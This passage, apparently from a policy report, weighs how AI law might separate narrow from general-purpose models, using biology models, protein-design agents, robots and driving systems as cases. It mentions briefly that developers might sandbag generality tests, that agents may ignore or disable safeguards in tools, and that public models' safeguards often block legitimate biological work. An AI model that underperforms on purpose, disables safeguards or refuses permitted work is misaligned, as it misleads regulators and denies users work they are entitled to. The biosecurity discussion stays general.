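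Geometric mean: (4.2 × 4.6 × 4.1 × 3.2)^(1/4) = 3.99

Harmonic mean: 4 ÷ (1/4.2 + 1/4.6 + 1/4.1 + 1/3.2) = 3.95

If the threshold is 4.0, the model qualifies as general-purpose under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two means, which penalise a weak domain more heavily. A regulator could instead count the domains in which the model reaches 4.0. It reaches 4.0 in three, so it would qualify if the rule required three domains but not if it required all four. Access to a calculator might raise its reasoning level enough for it to qualify under every rule. Burden and colleagues leave these choices to the authorities.

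The choice of average made little difference for the 15 real language models examined, whose abilities were fairly even, but the choice of threshold mattered a lot. The table below applies three thresholds to the reported arithmetic means.

| Threshold | General-purpose models (of 15) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | The four below, plus GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two smaller models |
| 4.0 | 4 | OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and two distilled models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
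| 4.5 | 1 | OpenAI's o1 |

Burden and colleagues prescribe no threshold, but they think 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model it would capture, but by their own figures GPT-4o has an arithmetic mean of 3.90 and would fall just short. Llama 3.1 405B would also fall short, at 3.73, although the compute rule would place it in the AI Act's upper tier. A distilled DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters would pass, at 4.13.

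The mismatch is even greater for small models. The smallest Llama model in the sample has about a billion parameters, the size Recital 98 associates with generality, but its mean is 1.61. A threshold low enough to include it would be less than half of 4.0.

I think ability level is a poor measure of generality, because it measures how hard a question a model can answer rather than how many kinds of question it can attempt. A chatbot that is mediocre at law, cookery and programming may still be far broader than any protein model. The Act requires competence as well as range, so the test should take some account of difficulty. But on the proposed human scale, a threshold of 4.0 would require a model to answer half the questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, which is a much higher standard than "competently" implies.

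All 15 models were also language models. The results show that ADeLe can rank such models, but Burden and colleagues did not test it on a speech transcriber, a chess model or any other system that a regulator might want to exempt. The evidence for compute thresholds has the same gap.

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but here a low score could free them from legal duties. Burden and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, and recommend controlled test conditions with restricted access to the questions. A developer could also get a low score unintentionally, by using a poor prompt or not giving the model useful tools, so the regulator would have to run the test or supervise it closely.

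### A protein model cannot take the test

Before any testing begins, Burden and colleagues exclude models that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions need not be written, and a few worked examples are enough. GraphCast accepts only states of the atmosphere as input, so an evaluator would rightly exclude it at this stage.

ESM3 is a harder case because its users choose the task by choosing which parts of a protein to supply and which to leave blank. If that counts as giving an instruction, ESM3 would move on to the tests. It would fail all of them, because the first version of ADeLe is entirely text and ESM3 cannot process the questions.

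That failure would show nothing about the model's range. A chatbot's model will also fail if it receives a raw sound file as a string of digits, however well it reasons. Burden and colleagues recognise this problem for other formats, and say that evaluators should match the test to the kind of input the developer built the model for. Their list of formats, which they call non-exhaustive, covers text, images, audio, movement and tables. Evaluators could add protein sequences, but they would then have to write a logic question in amino acids, and it isn't obvious that this is possible. They also couldn't norm the questions against human performance, since almost nobody can tell how a protein folds by reading its sequence.

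ESM3 therefore has no test result, and a regulator who recorded a zero would be treating an untestable model as a narrow one. The same mistake would be harmless for GraphCast, because its inputs and outputs already show how little it can do. With ESM3, the regulator would be assuming, without any evidence, that breadth within biology does not count as generality.

Burden and colleagues concede in a footnote that "task" and "wide range" have to be defined together. Their four domains are one way to do this, but they don't distinguish predicting a protein's structure from labelling its function. A regulator who wanted to measure breadth within biology could use existing biological benchmarks, but would first have to decide which biological tasks are distinct and how well a model must do each.

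Even specialists label these models inconsistently. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon, used Epoch AI's data to find protein engineering models. The search missed ESM-2 and ESM3 because the dataset labels both as "general purpose".

### A risk index for biological tools

A regulator concerned about biological weapons could assess hazard directly instead of measuring generality. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe published a risk index of AI tools for biology. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) outlines how the researchers built it.

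They defined eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, vaccine design, the prediction of pathogens' properties and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 leading ones to assess in detail. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the total as 1,107.) They assessed how useful each tool's abilities could be for misuse, how mature the tool was and how easily people could obtain it, then combined the results into one score.

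RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of the 57 tools (23 per cent) in its top band, "Red". It rated another 15 "Amber", meaning that they warranted case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could copy and modify them.

The figure for open tools needs some care because availability was part of the score, which made open tools more likely to reach the top band. Chan and colleagues also report a more informative result, that misuse-relevant capability did not correlate with accessibility across the assessed tools. Overall, developers did not restrict the tools with the most worrying abilities more than the others. Of the 57 tools, 47 had at least one open-source component.

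The index sorts biological models differently from the laws described so far. The European Commission's criterion leaves out nearly all of them, and the 2023 US executive order covered any that exceeded its compute threshold. Assessing hazard would single out about a quarter of the leading tools and exclude half, and nobody would have to decide whether a protein model is general.

It would be hard to base a law on the index as it stands. Manlangit and colleagues note that it doesn't name the tools it assessed, and they take this to be deliberate, since a public ranking of dangerous tools could guide people looking for one. But without the names, developers cannot find out or contest their tools' ratings, and outside scientists cannot check the judgements. RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear. It plans to publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments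 for trusted governments. Developers will get a calculator for rating their own tools, but RAND says it will not function as a safety certificate, and a legal exemption would need something much closer to one.

The ratings are also limited by how well assessors understand how harm might occur. Peppin and colleagues found in 2024 that research on this was often speculative. A rating for a tool on its own may not hold when an agent operates the tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this combination.

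### Few biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI looked for safeguards in 375 biological models and found them in fewer than 3 per cent, or about eleven models, a result that Bengio and colleagues cite in their review. Many of the other models probably don't need safeguards. A tool that predicts how stable an industrial enzyme will be, for example, poses little risk. The share of hazardous tools that have safeguards would be more useful to a regulator, but Epoch AI's overall figure doesn't provide it.

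Developers can leave sensitive data out of training, as ESM3's developers did, or try to remove dangerous knowledge afterwards. They can also restrict who uses the model, screen its inputs and outputs, or make it harder to fine-tune. Chan and colleagues argue that the methods used to make chatbots safe transfer poorly to biological models. One likely reason is that a chatbot request often reveals the user's purpose, while an amino acid sequence reveals very little about it.

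Restricting access is the simplest option for a company that runs its own model. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to such tools. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) points out that outsiders lose sight of what closed tools can do. The drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, for example, gives no external access to its latest models. A regulator could test those only with the company's agreement or a legal power to demand access.

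### Tests before release

Voluntary safeguards are rare, so some researchers want governments to make testing compulsory. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed in *AI and biosecurity: the need for governance* (*Science*, 2024) that national governments require evaluations of advanced biological models before release. They were concerned with models that could contribute substantially to a major epidemic or pandemic, and would have exempted most biological models.

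The tests would look for particular abilities, such as predicting which variants of a dangerous pathogen would spread more easily. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) call these "capabilities of concern" in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a later paper by a partly different group. Such a test doesn't depend on what else the model can do, so it would work equally well for a chatbot's model and a specialised one.

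There are far too many models to test them all, so someone has to choose which to test. Governments have used compute to select chatbots for scrutiny, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute indicates the capability and risk of biological tools. A quick assessment like the risk index might be a better filter, and only tools in its upper bands would then need full testing.

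The result of a hazard test depends heavily on what it measures. Chan and colleagues review several studies of how much language models help people with biological work. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4, its 2023 model, gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their success at laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. A regulator might call a model hazardous after testing only computer work, but clear the same model after testing only laboratory work. The laboratory trial also used models that are now well behind the best ones, so it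 is weak evidence about newer models.

Test results also depend on the tester's effort. Chan and colleagues report that a model with software for planning and using other tools can do more than the model alone. If a tester finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. The developer knows the model best and is usually best placed to test it thoroughly, but has the most to lose from a bad result. An independent tester has less reason to be lenient but may lack the expertise, computing power or full access to the model.

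Fine-tuning makes the problem worse for models that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned it on the missing kind of data, and it gained some of the ability it had lacked. Testing Evo 2 as released would not have shown that fine-tuning could do this. To find out what a malicious user could turn a model into, a tester has to do some of the same fine-tuning, which may produce a more dangerous model than the one under review.

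Testing can be dangerous too. A detailed report on what a model did well could help someone misuse it, and confirming that a harmful design works would require making it. Testers can reduce this risk by using harmless substitutes. For example, researchers have used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. This is good evidence that the models can design a simple working virus, but much weaker evidence about human pathogens, because, as Chan and colleagues stress, a dangerous one would need several further traits.

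All these tests require a finished model. The results can still come in time for a law that imposes duties if the developer waits for them before releasing the model, since nobody can recall the copies of an open model once it is out. They would always come too late for a halt on training.

### Controlling pathogen data by tiers

Training data can be controlled before a model is trained. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" and restricting access to the most sensitive data, instead of classifying the models trained on it.

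| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited users |
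| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes altered viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work inside a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where they can run their code on the data but can't take the data away. Staff would check anything leaving the system, and would not release the parameters of models trained there on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use systems like this for patient records, though not for training large AI models, which would require far more computing power.

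Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants, and the main funder of biological research would not enforce them. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. During a serious outbreak, the authorities would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

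This approach avoids much of the difficulty of separating narrow from general AI. A chatbot developer and a protein laboratory would need the same permission for the same data, regardless of what they were building or how much compute they used. It also wouldn't matter whether a model's data was "primarily" biological, as it did under the 2023 executive order. Bloomfield and colleagues add that securing the most sensitive data would make open models less worrying, because malicious users would lack the data to fine-tune them. Open science might therefore lose access to some data but be able to keep more models open.

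The scheme assumes that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the matching ability. The poor results of ESM3 and Evo 2 on viruses support this. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels protect. If large models can predict dangerous traits from data in the lower levels, the levels would need revision. Bloomfield and colleagues call their assignments of data to levels preliminary, and want researchers to test them by training models with and without particular datasets.

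The proposed rules would cover only new data, because it is hardly possible to recall data that is already public. They would therefore do more to slow the growth of dangerous abilities than to reduce existing ones. They would also need support from every country with major biological laboratories, since a dataset that one country publishes is available in all of them.

Pathogen data is also only one source of hazard. These tiers would not have affected MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that proposed toxic molecules, because it works with chemicals, not viruses. A company building a general-purpose model could comply by leaving out the restricted data, and a government that wanted to halt such models would still have to decide which ones are general.

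## Experiments on extending and combining models

Testing a model or controlling its training data is most useful if the model stays roughly as it was when it was classified, but it may not. A model trained only on one field's data might have wider abilities, and developers can turn a general language model into a scientific one. General models can also learn to do a specialist model's job, or act as agents that run the specialist model. Researchers have tested all four possibilities, mostly in biology, and the results vary considerably.

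### A DNA model that learns from examples

A language model can often learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without further training. This ability, called *in-context learning*, is a large part of why one model can serve so many purposes. Earlier work often attributed it to the particular statistics of human language, which would imply that a model trained only on DNA should lack it.

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra et al., 2025) tested this on Evo 2 with puzzles unrelated to biology. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, for example by flipping every digit. The model is given some worked examples and must then apply the rule to a new string. Evo 2 reads only the four letters of DNA, so the researchers randomly chose two letters to stand for 0 and 1, and another to separate the examples. With A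 for 0 and C for 1, the flipping rule turns ACACCCAA into CACAAACC. For Qwen3, a family of language models, they wrote the same puzzles in randomly chosen digits. They used 100 rules, built from 30 basic operations, and gave the models between 1 and 128 examples.

In both families, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 gave exactly the right answer more than 40 per cent of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model tested did so close to 35 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer among the examples did worse and did not improve with more examples. Evo 2 was therefore inferring something about the rule, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next letter of DNA.

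This is a long way from general competence. There are only 256 possible strings of eight binary digits, so with 128 examples Evo 2 had seen half of them and still got most of the answers wrong. Both model families did almost perfectly on rules whose output never changes, which raises the average. With a single example, Evo 2 did far worse than guessing the most common answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 clearly beat the 1-billion version, but the 40-billion version did hardly any better than the 7-billion one.

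Evo 2's lead over Qwen3 means little. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged only 12.5 per cent of the time, but it does this easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Breslow and colleagues deliberately chose an unfamiliar layout and concede that it may favour Evo 2, which was trained on long sequences of the same few letters. They call the result an existence proof and do not claim that Evo 2 is the better learner.

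The experiment suggests that Evo 2, unlike GraphCast, might pass the first check in the test that Burden and colleagues proposed for European law. That check accepts worked examples as instructions, though the largest version of Evo 2 needed 16 examples before it was reliably better than guessing. Evo 2 would then have to answer written questions, which it, like ESM3, cannot read. In the terms of Article 3(63), the puzzles show that a DNA model can be given a wide range of tasks, but not that it can perform them competently.

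Evo 2 also has gaps within its own field. In a cell's nucleus, DNA folds into loops and compartments that help control which genes are active. In *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model*, Lee (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter version million-letter stretches of DNA and altered the sites that shape this folding. The model did not distinguish these alterations from random ones of the same kind. It had learned the local pattern of the sites but not the larger structure they create, perhaps partly because its training data includes bacteria, which lack that structure. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) cites a November 2025 comparison in which broad DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

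On this evidence, training on DNA alone produces breadth within a domain and a modest ability to learn patterns from examples. It produces no more than that because of the data, not because of a lack of compute. The largest Evo 2 model used about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest Qwen3 model in the experiment used about 3.2 × 10²⁴, yet only Qwen3 can answer a question about tenancy law. So far, a regulator could exempt DNA models without accidentally exempting general-purpose models.

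### Language models adapted to biology

Starting from a general model raises the opposite question of whether specialising it makes it narrow. Google researchers built a model of cell biology on Gemma, the company's family of open language models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, reports that in 2025 the model produced a new hypothesis about the behaviour of cancer cells that pointed to a possible route to treatment. Although a biologist would call this a scientific model, the hypothesis is not evidence that it lost the abilities it had as a language model.

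OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is even harder to label as narrow or general. The company released it in April 2026 for biology, drug discovery and medical research, and only approved organisations can use it. Teran describes it as OpenAI's "first domain-specific frontier model", which combines the two categories lawmakers want to separate. On LABBench2, a benchmark of biological research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of eleven tasks. The largest gains were in designing the materials for molecular cloning, a standard way of copying pieces of DNA. It had no advantage on the other five tasks, so it was not clearly better at biology as a whole.

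Smaller adapted models have even more uneven results. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) compares general language models with three specialised ones on protein tasks described in ordinary language. TxGemma-9B, a version of Gemma for drug development, correctly answered every question about where in the cell a protein is found, but none about what the protein does there. NatureLM-8×7B, which works with molecules and proteins as well as text, identified disulfide bonds (a kind of chemical link within a protein) in 80 per cent of cases, the best result of any model, but scored zero on two other recognition tasks.

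The benchmark also includes protein redesign tasks. NatureLM and a third specialised model, SciReasoner-8B, met the request's fixed requirements 60 to 95 per cent of the time. But on a further criterion, the rationale behind the design, each scored zero in two of the three kinds of task. General models' scores fell more gradually as the criteria became more demanding. It seems that specialised training can produce a model that returns an acceptable sequence without a sound account of why it should work.

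Those zeros don't show that the adapted models have become narrow, because every task in the benchmark concerns proteins. A model that fails to explain a protein's solubility may or may not still be able to write a passable essay. To find out, someone would have to give a model the same broad set of tests, including some on law, programming and everyday reasoning, before and after its scientific training. A developer that wants an exemption is well placed to do this, since it has both versions.

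The category therefore depends on which test the law uses. A carve-out for models designed for science would probably exempt the Gemma cell model and GPT-Rosalind. Article 3(63) would classify them as general-purpose if they kept enough of their original range, whatever their developers call them. The EU's modification rule, based on a third of the original compute, determines who is responsible for the adapted model but not whether it is still general. As with the X-ray readers, two models with the same use can be treated differently under the law. That is defensible if the adapted model can still do everything else, but hard to justify if it cannot.

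### General models at specialists' own tasks

A developer can also add scientific data to a general model's training without specialising the model. Anthropic appears to have done this with the latest versions of its Claude models. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the start of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid. Tu chose a little-studied protein because a model can also learn famous proteins' sequences from scientific papers. As a control, Tu shuffled the amino acids, which preserves the protein's composition but destroys the order that evolution produced.

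Claude Fable 5.2 predicted real proteins far better than shuffled ones, and it beat every open protein language model in the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched ProtGPT3-10B, the largest of them. Both Claude models could also predict 56 proteins that had no close known relatives and first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. Models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, showed no sign of the ability. Tu concludes that the Claude models learned from databases of protein sequences. This is an inference from the models' behaviour, but it explains why equally capable models from other companies fail.

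Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, repeated part of the test. Fable 5.2 again did clearly better on real protein sequences than on shuffled ones, with 41 per cent right against 12 per cent, but it scored lower than in the earlier work, which had reported 59 per cent on the same questions. When they set the model to put less effort into each answer, its score on real sequences fell to 25 per cent. They suspect that the remaining difference comes from how they sampled answers and from extra text that their software added to the prompts, but they did not test this. Whether Fable 5.2 counts as matching the specialists can therefore depend on settings unrelated to its training.

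Predicting the next amino acid is the job for which many protein language models are trained, but it isn't what biologists want from them. Mungall and Joachimiak therefore tried tasks closer to a curator's work, which consists of labelling proteins in public databases. In one, they took 20 kinases, a family of enzymes, and replaced a single amino acid that the enzyme needs to do its chemistry. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon called all 20 original enzymes active and none of the altered ones. A model might pass by calling any altered protein inactive, so the researchers also made the same type of change at positions with no known function. The two Claude models called all 58 of these harmless-looking variants active. (The researchers did not run this control on the Gemini model, or measure in a laboratory whether any variant was active.)

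Other tasks separated the three models from Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to an earlier generation.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins for which the model named a correct family (of 45) | 39 | 35 | 20 | 7 |
| Shuffled sequences in which it "found" a family (of 60) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Local shape predicted correctly (12 recently released structures) | 76% | 73% | 69% | 54% |
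| Predicted contacts between distant parts that were correct (same 12) | 37% | 19% | 28% | 8% |

Always giving the single best answer would score 57 per cent on the local shapes, and chance is about 2 per cent on the contacts. The newer models score well above both baselines. The older model, Opus 4.6, scores below the baseline on shapes and only somewhat above chance on contacts. Twelve proteins are too few to rank the three newer models, and the settings differed between models, so the table is not a controlled measurement of progress. Still, a regulator who had tested Opus 4.6 and concluded that general models cannot read proteins would have had to revise that conclusion one generation later.

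Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold or any other specialist model on these proteins, so their results show that general models can do this kind of work, but not that they do it best. PG-LLM, a benchmark from summer 2026 whose results they summarise, provides a better direct comparison. It tested 13 general models by giving them a protein, a description of a laboratory measurement and a list of variants to rank by how well they would do on that measurement. Across 276 such tasks, the best general model, working without tools, outperformed most specialist predictors that work from the sequence alone, but did worse than the leading specialist.

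Specialist models have other advantages that accuracy figures leave out. AlphaFold's predictions come with confidence scores, whereas the general models' answers in Mungall and Joachimiak's tests were worded just as confidently when they were wrong and cited no source that a curator could check. None of the general models identified the protein's function correctly for more than half of the 12 recently released structures. Both newer Claude models misidentified one of the proteins, an artificial enzyme that cuts other proteins, as a natural protein from the surface of a bacterium.

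These findings complicate rules based on training data and rules that exempt scientific models. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained on "primarily" biological data, which probably would not have applied to the newer Claude models, even though they appear to have learned a lot about proteins. A halt on general models that exempted scientific ones would also stop some useful work on proteins, because general models now do some of that work. How much science would lose depends on how far specialist models stay ahead of general ones, and for most tasks in biology nobody has published the comparison.

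### Language models controlling robots

Outside biology, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task ten times in scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

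GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes playing the piano, using an abacus or fitting parts on a conveyor. In 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models were good at working out what to do and at repeatable movements, but poor at handling awkward objects.

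The success rates compare language models only with one another on fixed tasks, so they cannot show whether a model built for robots would do better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks both kinds together, using results from several robot-control benchmarks. In November 2026, language models held first and second place, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. Nine of the top ten entries were less than three months old. Playground, which also evaluates models for developers, adds that robots are still slow, that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that the smartest systems cost the most.

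Slowness is a serious limitation for some uses. A robot that takes several minutes to put away a cup is inconvenient, but a driving system has to respond many times a second. A language model could be the best available planner and still be too slow to steer. Developers can get around this by building a faster driving model on top of a language model, which again raises the question of whether the result counts as narrow or general-purpose.

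What a model can do with a robot also depends on how the two are connected. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot. The narrow controller carried out the language model's plan, so testing either one alone would not have shown what they could do together.

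### Agents that run specialist tools

The same division of labour is now common in protein design. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed *binders*, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target and can block or activate it. Designing a binder is a common first step towards a drug. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, reported that Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The company Adaptyv made and tested the designs. According to Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, 95 per cent of the 1,320 designs could be produced as proteins, and 354 (27 per cent) bound to their target.

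Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude designed the proteins by running at least seven specialist models that protein designers already use, rather than from its own knowledge of protein sequences. Some of these models propose the backbone of a new protein, ProteinMPNN chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and others predict whether the result will hold its shape and bind to the target. Claude decided what to run, passed the output of one tool to the next and chose which designs to send to the laboratory. In a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, experts had told it which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong.

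Claude, the general model, did very well when Adaptyv compared its results with those of human designers in Adaptyv's earlier competitions. In a second post, *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) reports an explanation from Brandon Frenz, a biochemist who designs proteins. Frenz credits the success mainly to ESMFold2, a new specialist model that Claude was prompted to use. ESMFold2 predicts how proteins fold and is especially good at judging binders. It had been out for only a few months, so most of those earlier competitors could not have used it.

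Frenz's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Testing it would take at least two more runs, one with Claude using an older folding model and one with human designers using ESMFold2. A third run, with a weaker language model following the same prompt, would show how capable the agent has to be. The existing laboratory results are good evidence that the combination works, but they don't establish which part is responsible. For a regulator, the fact that it works may matter more. Anthropic published the prompt, so other people can now use the expertise in it without having that expertise themselves. Horsman considers this the real innovation.

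The combination was expensive. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, and Horsman puts the multi-target run at 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the total was:

12,500 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

This compute is less than a fifth of the amount at which the European Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. More importantly, none of it counts towards any threshold, because it went into using existing models.

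Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how one of the company's internal general-purpose models rewrote the software of more than 30 open biological models in under four weeks. The biological models now run about four times as fast on average, and a low-memory mode lets users predict much larger groups of molecules on a single machine. These changes did not require new training, so the models' training compute stayed the same while the computing time needed to use them fell.

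*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures tool use under more controlled conditions. It gives 15 language models nine tasks from a protein-design workflow and also includes scores from human experts on three of those tasks. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Human experts (mean) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 to 0.92 for the best three |
| Generating variants with ProteinMPNN | 0.86 | None above the experts |
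| Choosing variants from AlphaFold 3's output | 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.92 for two of the best |

The language models were better than the experts at planning and at interpreting results, and at best equal to them at running the design tool. Some were already old when the study appeared in September 2026; Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.90 on the last task, dates from 2025. But a plan that scores well for completeness might still fail in practice, and the experts' low score for planning may partly reflect how much they chose to write down.

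### Why a rule for single models misses the combination

The Frontier Model Forum published a brief in July 2026 on what agents and biological tools might do together. It draws on interviews with experts, not its own experiments, and the Forum's member companies have an interest in how governments regulate agents. The brief distinguishes two dangers. Agents may let people with little training use tools that once required skill in both biology and computing. They may also let experts design something more dangerous than they could before.

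The first danger does not require the agent to know any new biology. Many specialist tools run from a command line, need carefully prepared input and return technical output that only a trained person can interpret. An agent can prepare the input, run the tool and interpret the output for the user. ABLE supports this part of the argument, since its language models handled most of these steps well, but it does not show how much a novice would gain. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups of novices the same tools, provide only one group with an agent, and compare what each group achieved.

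Suppose a task requires both a sensible plan and an accurate prediction of how a protein folds. A language model that can only plan and a folding model that can only predict would each fail if a regulator tested them separately, but a user who connected them would succeed. A law that classifies models one at a time can miss this combined ability. It would exempt the folding model as narrow, and regulators might then assess the language model without access to the folding model.

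The gap is smaller where the general model's provider already has duties. In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess the model's risks, and it could include specialist tools in its tests, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But new tools keep appearing after the assessment is over, as ESMFold2 did. Anyone can also attach tools to an openly available language model that falls below the threshold, and then neither the model nor the tools are in the upper tier. There are also too many combinations to test. Pairing each of the 57 tools in the risk index with each of the 15 language models in ABLE would make 855 combinations, and there are more when a model uses several tools at once, as Claude did with at least seven in its binder work.

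Ratings of individual tools go out of date for the same reason. The risk index scores a tool partly on how easily people can obtain it, and an agent that installs, runs and speeds up the tool makes it easier to use without anyone changing the model. Regulators also can't rely on safeguards inside the tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites work by RAND suggesting that agents may ignore or disable them, and it warns that abilities a developer withheld from a tool can sometimes be partly restored.

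The brief's remedies mostly avoid classifying models. Developers would monitor what an agent does across all its steps, because each request may look harmless by itself. Riskier workflows would need extra authorisation or human review. Companies that make DNA to order would screen orders, which works the same way whether a person, a narrow tool or an agent produced the sequence. Combining general models with scientific tools would remain a problem under a halt on new general models, even if every developer complied, because existing general models would still work and every improvement in the exempted tools would add to what they could do.

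### From test conditions to ordinary use

Successful experiments show what a model or combination can do under favorable conditions. The binder campaign had a prompt written by experts, a large computing budget and a company ready to make the proteins, and few users have all three. Public models also have safeguards that, according to people Teran interviewed, often block legitimate biological work, and GPT-Rosalind is closed to the general public. An ability can therefore exist in a laboratory for some time before many people can use it.

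Tests can also understate what ordinary users will achieve. Mungall and Joachimiak never ran Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort setting, and Artificial Analysis allowed each model only five practice attempts per task. Thousands of users trying different prompts, tools and budgets over several months will find approaches that no evaluator thought of. So a poor result in a short test is a weak reason to permanently classify a model as narrow.

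Benchmarks also do not show which of a model's abilities people will choose to use. Experts told Teran that scientists mostly use language models as "thought-partners", to summarise papers and suggest better questions, and seldom delegate research to them. One exception was OpenAI's GPT-5, which designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. Most automated laboratories can still automate only a particular workflow and cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

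## Observation of deployed systems: self-driving cars and weather forecasting

Driving systems and weather models are in daily use, and lawmakers usually have both in mind when they promise to leave narrow AI alone. But several driving companies now build on general-purpose models, while the best-known weather models still learn from data about the atmosphere and oceans and produce only forecasts.

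### EMMA: driving as questions and answers

Engineers long built driving systems from separate modules. One found pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data, another predicted their movements, and a third planned the car's path. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *EMMA* that modules are easy to debug but depend on interfaces that experts design in advance and that may not suit unfamiliar situations. EMMA was a research model from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. It was built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and did the work of several modules.

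Gemini takes in text and images and produces text, so the researchers turned driving into questions and answers. They gave the model video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It output the car's next positions, written as ordinary numbers. With a different prompt, the same model listed the objects nearby or traced the lanes. It could also reason in words before giving the car's next positions, describing the scene and giving the coordinates of a pedestrian who might step into the road.

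The researchers adapted Gemini by fine-tuning it on records of real driving. For path planning, they used self-supervision, with the car's later positions as the correct answers. Here self-supervision made a general model more specialised, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mark of general-purpose AI.

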